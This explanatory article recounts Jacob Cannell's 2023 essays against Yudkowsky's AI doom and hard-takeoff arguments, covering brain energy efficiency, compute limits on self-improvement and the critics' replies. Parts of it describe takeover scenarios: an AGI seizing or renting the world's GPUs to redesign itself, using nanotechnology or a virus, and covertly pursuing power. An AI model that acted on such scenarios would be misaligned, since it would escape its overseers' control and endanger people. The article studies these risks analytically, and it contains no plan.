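# Jacob Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" (2023) and its predictions about AI takeoff

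## Before 2023: Yudkowsky's claim about the brain and Cannell's analysis of its efficiency

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* is an essay that the engineer Jacob Cannell posted in April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects an AI of roughly human ability to improve itself very fast and then kill everyone. Cannell runs a market for renting graphics chips (GPUs) and has studied neuroscience and deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. He also considers AI dangerous, but he disputes that it would improve so suddenly, and he bases much of his case on the physics of the human brain. Yudkowsky had written that the brain wastes nearly all the energy it computes with, which would leave machines enormous room to do better, whereas Cannell had calculated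 that it wastes rather little.

### Yudkowsky's claim, 2008 and 2021

"Foom", or hard takeoff, is a jump from about human-level AI to something stronger than all of civilization within hours or days. It would supposedly happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky defended the idea in 2008 in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). There he suggested that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. He argued that a week sounds short to people, but a 2 GHz processor can carry out about 10^15 operations in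 a row in that time.

Yudkowsky made the efficiency claim in the same debate, in a post of 8 December 2008. He wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that each synaptic operation (a signal crossing the junction between two neurons) gives off about a million times the minimum heat physically required for a one-bit operation. He concluded that it was possible in principle to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking it, cooling it or using exotic hardware. His reasoning was that if each operation used a millionth of the energy, the same power would support a million times as many operations per second.

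The physical minimum is the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must lose as heat to erase one bit. The physicist Jess Riedel explained in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that it equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (eV).

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, restated the claim in an imaginary dialogue with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had put the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-equivalent mind that used fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He thought so partly because chips are much faster at serial computation. A typical neuron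 fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do no more than about 100 steps in sequence in a perceptual instant, while a chip can do a billion in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its jobs in turn, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, because some steps need the results of others. Yudkowsky therefore expected that some tasks that take the brain a vast number of operations would take a chip few.

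Yudkowsky also argued from biology. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to work on it. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. As a result, he wrote, the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. The brain's software for general intelligence is much younger than the neuron, and he thought it would reach less than 1% of the theoretical best.

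The passage gives no calculation for the half million, though a figure of that size is not outlandish. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) estimated that a neuron uses 10 million times as much energy per bit as the Landauer limit, and more than a billion times as much once they counted inhibition, the signals that hold a neuron back from firing. They called this gap the one disturbing exception to the evidence that the brain is economical with energy.

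A gap of a million, which is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or about twenty doublings of hardware performance, would make foom easier. If an AI matched the brain while that much room remained, it could help design better chips and code, and then run on them. Yudkowsky also had other arguments. In the 2008 debate, he pointed to how much more humans achieve than chimpanzees despite the small difference between their brains, and to how easily an AI could acquire a thousand times more hardware. He thought any one of his arguments could be enough for a hard takeoff, so refuting the efficiency claim would not refute the others.

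### Cannell's derivation

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) tried to work out from physics the minimum energy a machine would need to do the brain's work. He considered only conventional computers, which, like brains and today's chips, lose a bit's energy as heat when they erase it. He left out reversible computers, which are mostly hypothetical and would recover most of that energy.

He began with the limit itself. The 0.02 eV figure buys a bit that is wrong half the time. In the standard approximation, the chance that heat flips a switch with an energy barrier E is

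p ≈ e^(−E/kT)

and at room temperature kT is about 0.026 eV. A barrier of 0.02 eV therefore gives an error rate near one half, and 0.1 eV gives about 2%. Fast, reliable digital logic needs something closer to 1 eV, or fifty times the textbook minimum. (Cannell quotes an error rate of 10^-25 at 1 eV. The formula gives about 10^-17 there and reaches 10^-25 only near 1.5 eV, a slip that hardly affects the argument.)

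Wires take up most of the volume of both brains and chips. To estimate their energy use, Cannell borrowed a model from the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, who treat any computer as a mosaic of molecule-sized tiles. A wire is then a row of tiles that each pass a bit along, and each tile uses the energy needed for one bit. With tiles about a nanometre long, a wire uses roughly 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre at 1 eV per tile, and a tenth of that at 0.1 eV. Published measurements for wires on real chips fall in this range. The brain has around a billion metres of wiring, which carries on average perhaps 10 bits a second, so the model predicts that it uses about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones.

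Cannell found further support in a 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Merkle calculated that a nerve signal uses 5 × 10^-15 joules to jump from one gap in the fibre's insulation to the next. Spread over a millimetre, that is only about twice the Landauer limit per nanometre. The comparison is meaningful only if the limit applies to every nanometre of wire, a premise that physicists disputed in 2023.

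Cannell's derivation centers on the synapse, which he treats as an analog multiplier. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored connection strength and adds the result to a running total, which is also the basic operation of an artificial neural network. The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds. If each event counts as one to ten simple operations, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

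An analog device represents a number by a crowd of charge carriers, and its precision depends on how far the size of the crowd stands out from random noise. With N carriers that each go astray with probability p, the usable precision in bits is

b ≈ log₂N − ½ log₂(2πe·N·p(1−p))

The first term is the most information that N carriers could hold, and the second is the information lost to noise. At the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts, p is about 0.06. The factor 2πe·p(1−p) is then very close to 1, so b ≈ ½ log₂N. Eight bits of precision therefore require 2^16 carriers, about 65,000, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, they use 10,000 eV per operation, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. The predicted number of carriers also agrees with estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse fires.

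Ten thousand electronvolts is half a million times the Landauer limit, so what Yudkowsky counted as the brain's waste is almost exactly what Cannell derived as the minimum energy for the job. They therefore disagree mostly about what a synapse does with its energy. The ions are nearly all waste if each synaptic event is worth only a single bit, but they are needed for precision if it is worth an eight-bit multiplication on noisy parts.

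The estimate therefore depends heavily on the figure of eight bits. Cannell gave three grounds for it: artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, measured synapses in the hippocampus hold about 5, and digital multipliers become more efficient above roughly 8. But the number of carriers grows as 2^(2b) for b bits, so at 5 bits the minimum falls by a factor of 64. Cannell acknowledged that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but replied that the precise ones dominate the average. That is probably right, but it makes the answer sensitive to the number of precise synapses.

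Together, wires and synapses need between a fraction of a watt and 2 watts, and Cannell put the brain's actual power budget at 10 watts. As a cross-check, he noted that a 2021 GPU had a nominal throughput similar to the brain's, drew about 300 watts, and was within one or two orders of magnitude of its own limit.

### Speed, memory and heat

If energy is so limited, the brain's slowness looks like an adaptation to save power. Low voltage does not explain it, since circuits at the brain's voltage could still switch a thousand times faster. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. This is Cannell's answer to the millionfold speed-up proposed in 2008, which works only if each operation can use a million times less energy.

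A fixed amount of power can run either a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. Brains have large, slow memory and store data where they compute, whereas GPUs keep most of their data a few centimetres from their processors. To simulate one cycle of a brain-sized network, a GPU would have to move about 10^15 bits over that distance. At 100 cycles a second, moving the data alone would take 300 kilowatts. The network also would not fit on a single GPU of 2021, which had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. About a thousand GPUs could hold it and run a thousand copies at once, each at roughly the speed of a human brain.

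Cannell replied separately to the argument from serial steps. He wrote that counting operations leaves out the time needed to fetch data, and that a purely serial computer 10 centimetres square would manage only a few billion operations a second if it had to fetch data from across its memory. The brain recognizes objects in a dozen to a hundred steps, which leaves few to cut. A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* disagreed, using the sine function as an example. A chip that must produce a sine in 2 clock cycles needs a large table of stored answers, whereas one with 200 cycles can calculate it with almost no memory. The reader argued that evolution had only slow neurons, so it could never have found serial algorithms that save memory in this way. Cannell answered that parallel methods are generally more efficient once the energy used by the wires is included. Neither could say how much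 of intelligence could be computed serially with similar savings.

Heat limits how far a computer can shrink. Cannell calculated that a brain losing its 10 watts by radiation alone would get hot enough to boil its blood, and that the same brain at a tenth of the radius would reach about 1,180 kelvin (900 °C). This is the weakest step in the post, since neither brains nor chips cool mainly by radiation. Another commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts. Cannell's estimates for wires and synapses do not depend on the radiation calculation.

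### From an efficient brain to a slower takeoff

Cannell's analysis covers only the brain's hardware, and a footnote excludes the efficiency of what people learn to do with their brains. He had set out his view of the mind's software in a 2015 LessWrong post, "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine". He argued that the cortex and the structures around it form one general learning system, which learns vision or language from the data it receives. On the rival theory, evolved modularity, the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. Cannell attributes Yudkowsky's low opinion of the brain's software to this theory. If Cannell is right, a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with more training, and a self-improving AI has fewer of evolution's mistakes to correct.

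The evidence on learning in *Brain Efficiency* is more mixed than the evidence on energy. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, which is as many as Cannell estimates a professional plays in a career. But OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on roughly 100 billion words, ten times as many as an older person has taken in, and still fell well short of human ability. Cannell read this as a sign that AI researchers had more to learn from the brain.

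Cannell concluded that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, a radius of about 10 centimetres for shedding heat, and a lifetime of some 10 billion moments of experience. He estimated that its energy efficiency is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size, or within a few orders of magnitude if the size can change, and that the brain is one or two orders of magnitude larger than it strictly has to be. The claim covers work that brains evolved for, such as vision, and he granted that they are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. In a summary he wrote for *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he placed the brain near the "pareto frontier" for practical 10-watt computers. A design is on this frontier if it cannot improve in one respect, such as energy, size or speed,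 without getting worse in another.

He reasoned that if brains were six orders of magnitude below the limit, artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks) could arrive with perhaps two decades of hardware progress still to come, and an intelligence explosion could make that progress in a short time. But if brains are near the limit, he argued, AGI becomes feasible only towards the end of Moore's law, the long trend of shrinking transistors, and takeoff is slower because there is little left to gain from better chips.

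Readers questioned this inference as soon as the post appeared. One compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently per calorie but still lose to jets, because jet fuel is cheap and passengers pay for speed. Cannell agreed that needing a hundred or a thousand times as much energy would not stop AI, and said the real shortage was knowledge of the right algorithms. He estimated that if the brain's remaining secrets were known, a thousand GPUs could train a brain-sized network in about a month for $1 million, and then run a thousand copies of it at a kilowatt each.

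## April 2023: the argument against a sudden takeoff and what it predicts

In April 2023 Cannell turned his analysis of the brain into an argument about AI risk. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he attributed four premises to Yudkowsky:

1. The human brain is inefficient hardware.
2. The mind's software is inefficient too, a tangle of makeshift parts left over from evolution.
3. There is enormous room for better software and hardware, the latter mainly through Drexlerian nanotechnology: molecular machines, as the engineer Eric Drexler imagined them, that build objects atom by atom and can copy themselves.
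4. The space of possible minds is vast and human minds fill a tiny part of it, so an AI will almost certainly have an alien mind.

Given these premises, a team builds a human-level AGI, which rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, develops nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or hours. Cannell considered every premise mostly wrong. He reasoned that there is little room for recursive self-improvement if brains and minds are already efficient, and that doom is not the default outcome, even after a fast takeoff, if AI minds resemble human ones. He answered the premise about the brain's hardware with the earlier calculation that a conventional 10-watt computer could not do much better, but the other premises needed separate arguments.

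### The mind's software

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had made evolved modularity influential. In this view, the mind is built from special-purpose parts. Cannell thought that if this were true, copying the brain would probably not produce AGI, because there would be no single method to copy. Human intelligence would come from some new ingredient that other primates lack, and a designer could improve on it enormously, because humans would have only the first crude version.

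In Cannell's theory of universal learning, the one basic method is approximate Bayesian inference, which revises a model of the world as data come in. Cannell held that this method had evolved several times and that AI researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s. The rest is mostly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A human brain gets about ten times as much training compute as other primate brains, with roughly a threefold increase from its size and another threefold increase from a longer childhood. He thought this was enough to make language possible.

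The two theories therefore suggest different routes to AGI, and Cannell treated OpenAI's GPT models as the test. OpenAI had trained a general-purpose network on more and more text and reached what he called proto-AGI without designing separate modules for grammar or reasoning. This is strong evidence that a general learner can pick up language and much else from data. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because the models needed far more data than a person gets. Cannell himself estimated that GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 human lifetimes' worth. He explained the difference as a choice about how to use compute, since the same amount can train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network a hundredth of the size for much longer. The smaller network ends up knowing more than any person but is worse than an expert at handling new problems.

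It is less clear whether Yudkowsky failed this test. Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky had in effect bet against neural networks by hiring mathematicians and philosophers. A commenter replied that their research was meant to describe what people should want from an AI, however it was built. Cannell largely agreed, and granted that Yudkowsky had been careful about making falsifiable predictions since 2008. So GPT's success discredits Yudkowsky's evident scepticism about neural networks more than it does any forecast he had recorded.

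### Chips and nanotechnology

One of Cannell's two arguments against large hardware gains was based on the history of chips. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, he wrote, chips should have overtaken it easily before Moore's law ended. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, was approaching the smallest features it could manufacture, and the brain still used less energy for comparable work. Cannell expected that matching the brain's efficiency would require neuromorphic chips, which store data where they compute, as brains do.

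Cannell's other argument was that no superintelligence could build nanotechnology much more efficient than a living cell. He claimed that energy is the main constraint on molecular machines that copy themselves, and that cells, which are already such machines, copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the minimum energy. He added in the follow-up that the most practical nanotechnology would resemble biology. An AI that used it to build a computer would get something like a million brains in vats, which would save energy but take years or decades to learn anything.

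Even if Cannell was right about cells, his argument limits only how little energy a tiny machine can use, not how tough it can be or how much damage it can do. He acknowledged that an AGI might kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, but set this aside because Yudkowsky's scenario involved machines made of diamond-like material. He said only briefly that he expected humanity to be very hard to kill with a virus.

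### Alien minds

Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. Cannell replied that the size of the space of possible minds does not matter if training always starts from human examples. He compared training on internet text to distillation, in which engineers train one network on another's inputs and outputs until it behaves similarly. Because human brains produce the text, he argued, a language model is partly a distilled human mind. He claimed to have predicted that such models would share human quirks. As examples, he noted that GPT-4 could write poems but struggled to multiply large numbers, and that it responded to flattery.

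A commenter objected that copying people's errors does not show that a model thinks as they do, because imitating human thought is only one way to get good at predicting text. Cannell answered that every sentence online had passed through someone's brain word by word, and that with enough data a network could fill in whatever the text left out.

Another reader had more direct evidence. He had trained a small language model on sessions with a Python interpreter, a program that does not make careless mistakes, and the model still made mistakes like an inattentive person's. These errors could not simply have been copied from the data. But he also noted that a few odd strings of characters made GPT models fail in ways no human would. The evidence supports some likeness between the two kinds of mind, and Cannell limited his conclusion accordingly. He thought that distillation defeated the argument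 that AGI would be misaligned by default, but did not by itself show that AGI would be aligned.

### What foom would require

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 27 April 2023) focused on the speed of takeoff. Cannell considered foom the most obviously dangerous scenario because humanity would have only one chance to get alignment right. Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they did the calculations before going ahead. Cannell wanted a comparable analysis of foom, though he admitted that a detailed plan for foom would be too dangerous to publish. The post first called a fast foom "unlikely", but he later changed this to "possible but unlikely".

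He defined an agent's intelligence, I, as the mutual information between the actions open to it now and the future states of the world that it could observe. Roughly, this measures how much its choices can affect what happens. He then proposed a ceiling:

I = min( I/FLOP × FLOP/J × J , I/FLOP × FLOP/$ × $ )

The first factor in each product is software efficiency, or how much capability a system gets from each operation. The second is hardware efficiency, measured per joule or per dollar. The third is the energy or money available. The smaller product sets the limit. A thousandfold gain might come from a thousand times as many chips, or from a tenfold improvement in each of the three factors. The formula is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about how fast each factor can grow.

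Cannell thought hardware could not grow fast enough for a sudden takeoff. New chips take months or years to develop, and he had already ruled out nanotechnology, so an AI would have to rent or hack existing chips.

### A limit on the first week

Suppose that an AI does seize them all. To improve itself it must design a better system and then train it, so the available compute limits how quickly it can complete a cycle. From Nvidia's revenue and prices, Cannell estimated that the company sold a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year and that fewer than a million were in use. Each could do about 10^15 operations a second, and a week has about 6 × 10^5 seconds:

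10^6 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP/s × 6 × 10^5 s = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

Cannell used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level system. He assumed about 10^14 synaptic events a second, equivalent to as many as 10^16 ordinary GPU operations, which gives a total of between 10^23 and 10^25 operations over about 32 years. GPUs move data much more slowly than they calculate, so he raised the range to between 10^24 and 10^26. GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 10^25 operations, fell in the middle. He assumed that each level above human would need ten times the compute of the one before.

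If human level requires 10^26, the next level requires 10^27, which is more than the 6 × 10^26 available in a week. If human level requires 10^24, Cannell wrote, the AI could gain "perhaps 3 levels" in a week. This is slightly too high, because the first two levels require 10^25 and 10^26, which leaves 4.9 × 10^26, about half of the 10^27 needed for the third. The table shows how long each level would take with all the world's GPUs running at full speed.

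| Compute to train a human-level system | First level above human | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

The result depends heavily on the size of a step. Cannell noted that successive GPT models seemed to be a hundredfold apart rather than tenfold. With steps of that size, even the case requiring the least compute would yield one level in the first 28 hours and the next after another four months.

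In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he listed four conditions for a foom of this kind, and thought it improbable that all of them would hold:

- A nearly human-level AGI has the money or hacking ability to get a very large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day. Cannell estimated that about 10% were available to rent, and that renting every flagship GPU would cost $20 million a day.
- The AGI's design is far better than anything other teams are working on.
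- Training spread across the whole planet works about as well as training in one place. Otherwise the usable compute falls by a factor of 10 to 100, and each cycle takes 10 to 100 times as long.
- Training a human-level system takes 10^24 operations or fewer.

He also named four developments that would make foom more likely: evidence that matching the brain takes compute near the low end of his range, breakthroughs in decentralized training, many more GPUs for rent, and a faster Moore's law. He expected better chips to loosen the limit over time, but thought each year without foom would make a takeover harder, since people would have better AI of their own.

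The calculation leaves out software improvements. If every redesign cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, each level would need no more compute than the one before, and an AI starting from 10^24 could complete dozens of cycles in a week. The case against foom therefore depends mainly on how much software can improve, and Cannell thought most of the uncertainty was there.

### Why he expected no sudden leap in software

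Cannell's main argument was that evolution and human researchers had both arrived at neural networks after long searches. Evolution had tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar designs in distantly related animals. A design many orders of magnitude better would have to be very hard to find, fully general, and fast on chips that manufacturers increasingly built for existing methods. In a footnote, Cannell said he had found potential gains of perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but that much of this would be necessary just to reach powerful AGI.

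Cannell used video games as an example of how quickly software reaches the limits of hardware. Programmers took only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of machines, and a modern game engine will never run on an Atari 2600. The example shows that software catches up quickly when many people are working on it, but it is less informative about AI algorithms, because nobody knows what the best possible program would look like.

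Yudkowsky had cited AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell answered that AlphaZero had used thousands of chips and played far more games than any human expert by the time it overtook them. He also argued that a small, fast network is enough for Go because the game is so simple, while huge networks like the brain are more useful in the real world. When a commenter pointed out that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a more complicated video game, Cannell replied that one cheap processor core could simulate the game's world perfectly. He suggested driving as a better test. He added that he did expect superhuman AGI, but that its abilities would grow predictably with compute.

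Cannell also answered Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. He argued that language had already caused a foom in humans by letting brains share what they learned and build on it across generations. He thought such a change happens only once and that AI will inherit its results. Several readers doubted that it happens only once. One pointed out that humans had tools and probably language for a very long time before farming, and that a few new ideas in Renaissance Europe later led to the Industrial Revolution. Another wrote that language transmits only a fraction of what an expert knows, while an AI could copy its whole mind. Cannell agreed that much expertise dies with people, but thought that civilization had already written down most of what mattered. The objection about copying seems stronger, since copying a trained mind is a new way of sharing knowledge and requires no new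 hardware.

Another objection was that Einstein achieved far more than an average scientist, though their brains were about the same size. If small differences in "software" matter that much, an AI with still better software might achieve even more. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that he saw no sign that any of the 100 billion people who have ever lived was ten times as capable as John von Neumann. This suggests a limit on what human brains can do, but better algorithms may not share it.

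A commenter argued that AIs as good at research as the staff of OpenAI or DeepMind would help design better AI researchers and rapidly speed up progress. Cannell replied that he could almost have written this himself. He disagreed only with the commenter's prediction that quick adjustments to existing models would replace most large training runs. He thought models would still need large runs to gain lasting knowledge, so compute would continue to determine how fast AI progressed.

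### The danger he still saw

Cannell regarded AI as the greatest risk facing humanity. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10%, compared with more than 50% for Yudkowsky, and said the difference had no obvious major consequences for policy. He did not explain how he arrived at his estimate. Readers complained that he should have stated his concern about AI risk at the start, because the opening seemed to dismiss the danger.

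The danger Cannell described was mostly economic. AGIs in data centres would take most of the better-paid intellectual jobs, while people remained useful for physical work because the human body is an efficient general-purpose robot. An AGI that sought power would therefore have reason to keep people alive and pursue control covertly. It would not age, so it could wait. He told his readers that they would probably die when they could no longer afford the technology that kept them alive. If AI caused extinction, he expected it to happen slowly, as machines outcompeted people.

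### The predictions

Cannell did not collect his forecasts in one place. The two posts and his comments on them contain seven that later events could support or contradict:

1. **No foom within days.** In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he gave foom a low probability.

2. **Smooth but accelerating progress.** In a comment on the same post, he called the economist David Roodman's model of long-run growth the best guide to the near future. In this model, growth itself speeds up as the economy expands, until output becomes infinite on paper at a median date of 2047. Cannell gave that year in one comment and about 2048 in another, and expected things to become strange only late in the 2020s. A reader pointed out that Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it allows for a much earlier date.

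3. **AGI at roughly GPT-4's training compute, and superintelligence at far more.** He made this forecast in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. In the comments he imagined a superintelligence equal to 10 billion human brains, which at 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts per brain would need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts. He conceded that taking over the world would probably require less.

4. **Limited gains in software.** *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* allows for a few orders of magnitude but no sudden leap of many, and predicts that large neural networks will remain about the best approach.

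5. **Slow growth in GPU supply and an approaching end to Moore's law.** In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell wrote that a data centre with a million GPUs would cost over $100 billion and was impossible unless Nvidia grew about tenfold. He thought transistors could become another 10 to 100 times denser, but that the energy they use to switch could fall much less. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered him a $1,000 bet that computation per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years for six years. They never agreed on terms. Cannell later explained that he meant transistor density, and that he expected computation to go on getting somewhat cheaper even after Moore's law ended.

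6. **No strong nanotechnology.** In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he ruled out self-copying machines that use significantly less energy than living cells, even if a superintelligence designs them.

7. **Human-like AI minds.** He predicted in the same post that systems trained on human text would share many human biases, quirks and weaknesses.

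## April to July 2023: the replies

Some readers disputed Cannell's physics, while others accepted most of it but doubted that it mattered much for AI risk. The first long reply appeared on 24 April 2023 and dealt only with the physics.

### Which limit the brain is near

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong user DaemonicSigil rejected three steps in Cannell's derivation. One was the claim that a reliable bit requires about fifty times the Landauer limit in energy. DaemonicSigil traced this to a passage where the computer scientist Michael Frank temporarily assumes that a machine loses all the energy holding a bit when it erases the bit. In principle, a machine could recover most of that energy and lose only about 0.02 eV, however reliable the bit was.

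Cannell answered that Landauer and the engineers Zhirnov and Cavin had reached similar figures, and that every conventional computer does throw the energy away. He compared the Landauer limit to the speed of light, saying a machine could reach it only by running extremely slowly or getting half its bits wrong. DaemonicSigil later worked through the mathematics and concluded that about kT of energy is enough to erase a bit reliably. The factor of fifty therefore describes ordinary electronics but is not a law of physics.

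DaemonicSigil also denied that multiplication has to be analog. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs to erase at most 16 input bits, which takes 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Cannell called this figure nonsense because it leaves out the circuit. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do everything a synapse does, including storing and updating the connection strength. At 1 eV per transistor, or 10 eV with the wiring included, each operation would use at least 100,000 to 1 million eV.

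The remaining objection, about wires, was that moving a bit need not use energy, even though erasing one does. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already granted that light and superconductors can carry signals almost without loss, but he considered optical parts too big for the short links inside a chip and superconductors impractical. DaemonicSigil thought he had dismissed superconductors too quickly, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The larger complaint was that Cannell was now arguing about engineering, while his main claim relied on the authority of thermodynamics.

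The size of the disagreement is clearest in the energy used per operation. A brain that performs 10^14 operations a second on 10 watts uses 10^-13 joules, or about 600,000 eV, per operation. DaemonicSigil put Cannell's analog minimum at about 6,000 eV, somewhat below the 10,000 eV you get by rounding the number of charge carriers up to 100,000.

| Standard of comparison | Least energy per operation | The brain uses |
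|---|---|---|
| Conventional digital circuit (Cannell) | 100,000 to 1 million eV | 0.6 to 6 times as much |
| Conventional analog device (Cannell) | about 6,000 eV | about 100 times as much |
| Ideal digital device (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 eV | about 2 million times as much |

(If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, every multiple in the last column is ten times smaller.)

So the two were largely measuring the brain against different limits. DaemonicSigil's result is within a factor of four of Yudkowsky's half million, and the ten-million-fold gap that Levy, Berger and Fleidervish estimated in 2014 also comes from comparing the brain with the textbook limit. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so every time.

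Cannell did not think this weakened his case. He argued that Yudkowsky was wrong about the brain if he meant conventional computers. If Yudkowsky meant reversible ones, Cannell said, a near-future AI could not exploit the gap, because nobody knew how to build them and almost nobody besides Frank was trying. He added that someone checking whether a particular bomb will ignite the atmosphere doesn't have to show that no future technology ever could. This is a good answer for an AI confined to existing chips, but a weaker one for an AI that can invent new chips. A commenter complained that Cannell kept switching between the two cases.

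### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, after skimming Cannell's analysis without checking its numbers. He said the claim failed "a basic sanity check". A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter per spike, he pointed out, and thousands of ions then cross the cell membrane. The cell must pump them all back, and each step is irreversible. He could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit.

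Cannell answered that a synapse has to store its connection strength and keep adjusting it, as well as multiply. He thought the storage needed about 8 bits because learning adds up many small, noisy changes, though 4 bits might be enough for using what had been learned. Yudkowsky responded that none of this explained why the job should take 10,000 times as many molecules and ions as a minimal signal.

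Cannell's own formula partly supports both him and Yudkowsky. An analog device needs about 65,000 charge carriers for 8 bits of precision but only about 16,000 for 7, so the last bit accounts for three quarters of the carriers. A digital device needs only one more switch to store an extra bit. In that sense most of the ions are redundant, as Yudkowsky said. But they are only wasteful if something else could do the same job with less energy, and Cannell's estimate for digital circuits suggests that conventional transistors could not.

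Yudkowsky also thought the analysis implied that GPUs were close to the limit of what is possible, which he found absurd. Cannell said it did not. Fetching one 8-bit number from a GPU's memory takes about 10^-11 joules, so 10^14 fetches a second would use a kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power. Yudkowsky accepted that he had misunderstood this part but did not withdraw his main objection.

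Another commenter asked whether the brain needs all those multiplications. Simulating a container of gas might take 10^15 operations a second, but nobody would say that the gas performs them. Engineers can also remove many connections from an artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and the same may be true of a brain. Cannell replied that people rate a GPU by the operations it can perform, however badly a program uses them, and that he was rating the brain in the same way. His answer is consistent, but it leaves open how much thinking the brain gets out of each operation, which is a question about software, where he had less evidence.

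### The prize and the dispute over wires

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had announced the prize on 26 April. He admired Cannell's analysis and wondered why so few people had discussed it. He promised to reward technical arguments that moved the debate forward, whichever side they supported. Cannell contributed some of the prize money. The contest drew more than a hundred comments. On 24 July, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and a user called spxtr in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

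Much of the winning material concerned wires. In Cannell's tile model, a wire copies a bit and erases the old one at every nanometre. Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, objected in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that wires don't work like this. The Landauer limit applies when one bit overwrites another because two independent bits can be in four states (00, 01, 10 and 11), but only two (00 and 11) remain afterwards, and this reduction must release heat. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, however, the voltage along the rest rises almost at once, so neighbouring stretches never hold different values and there is nothing to erase.

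Byrnes explained the energy use of real wires differently. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier. Energy rises with the square of voltage, so wires use roughly a million times more than necessary. His formula for a wire at transistor voltage gives a result close to Cannell's supposed minimum. The fact that Cannell's model matches measurements on real chips is therefore poor evidence for it, since standard electronics predicts much the same numbers.

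Saving that factor of a million would be very hard, because it would take either billions of tiny converters to raise the voltage at each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes listed several candidates, including microscopic mechanical contacts and transistors based on quantum tunnelling. He thought at least some were physically sound but didn't expect them in commercial chips soon. A group at IBM had worked on one kind of converter and apparently given up.

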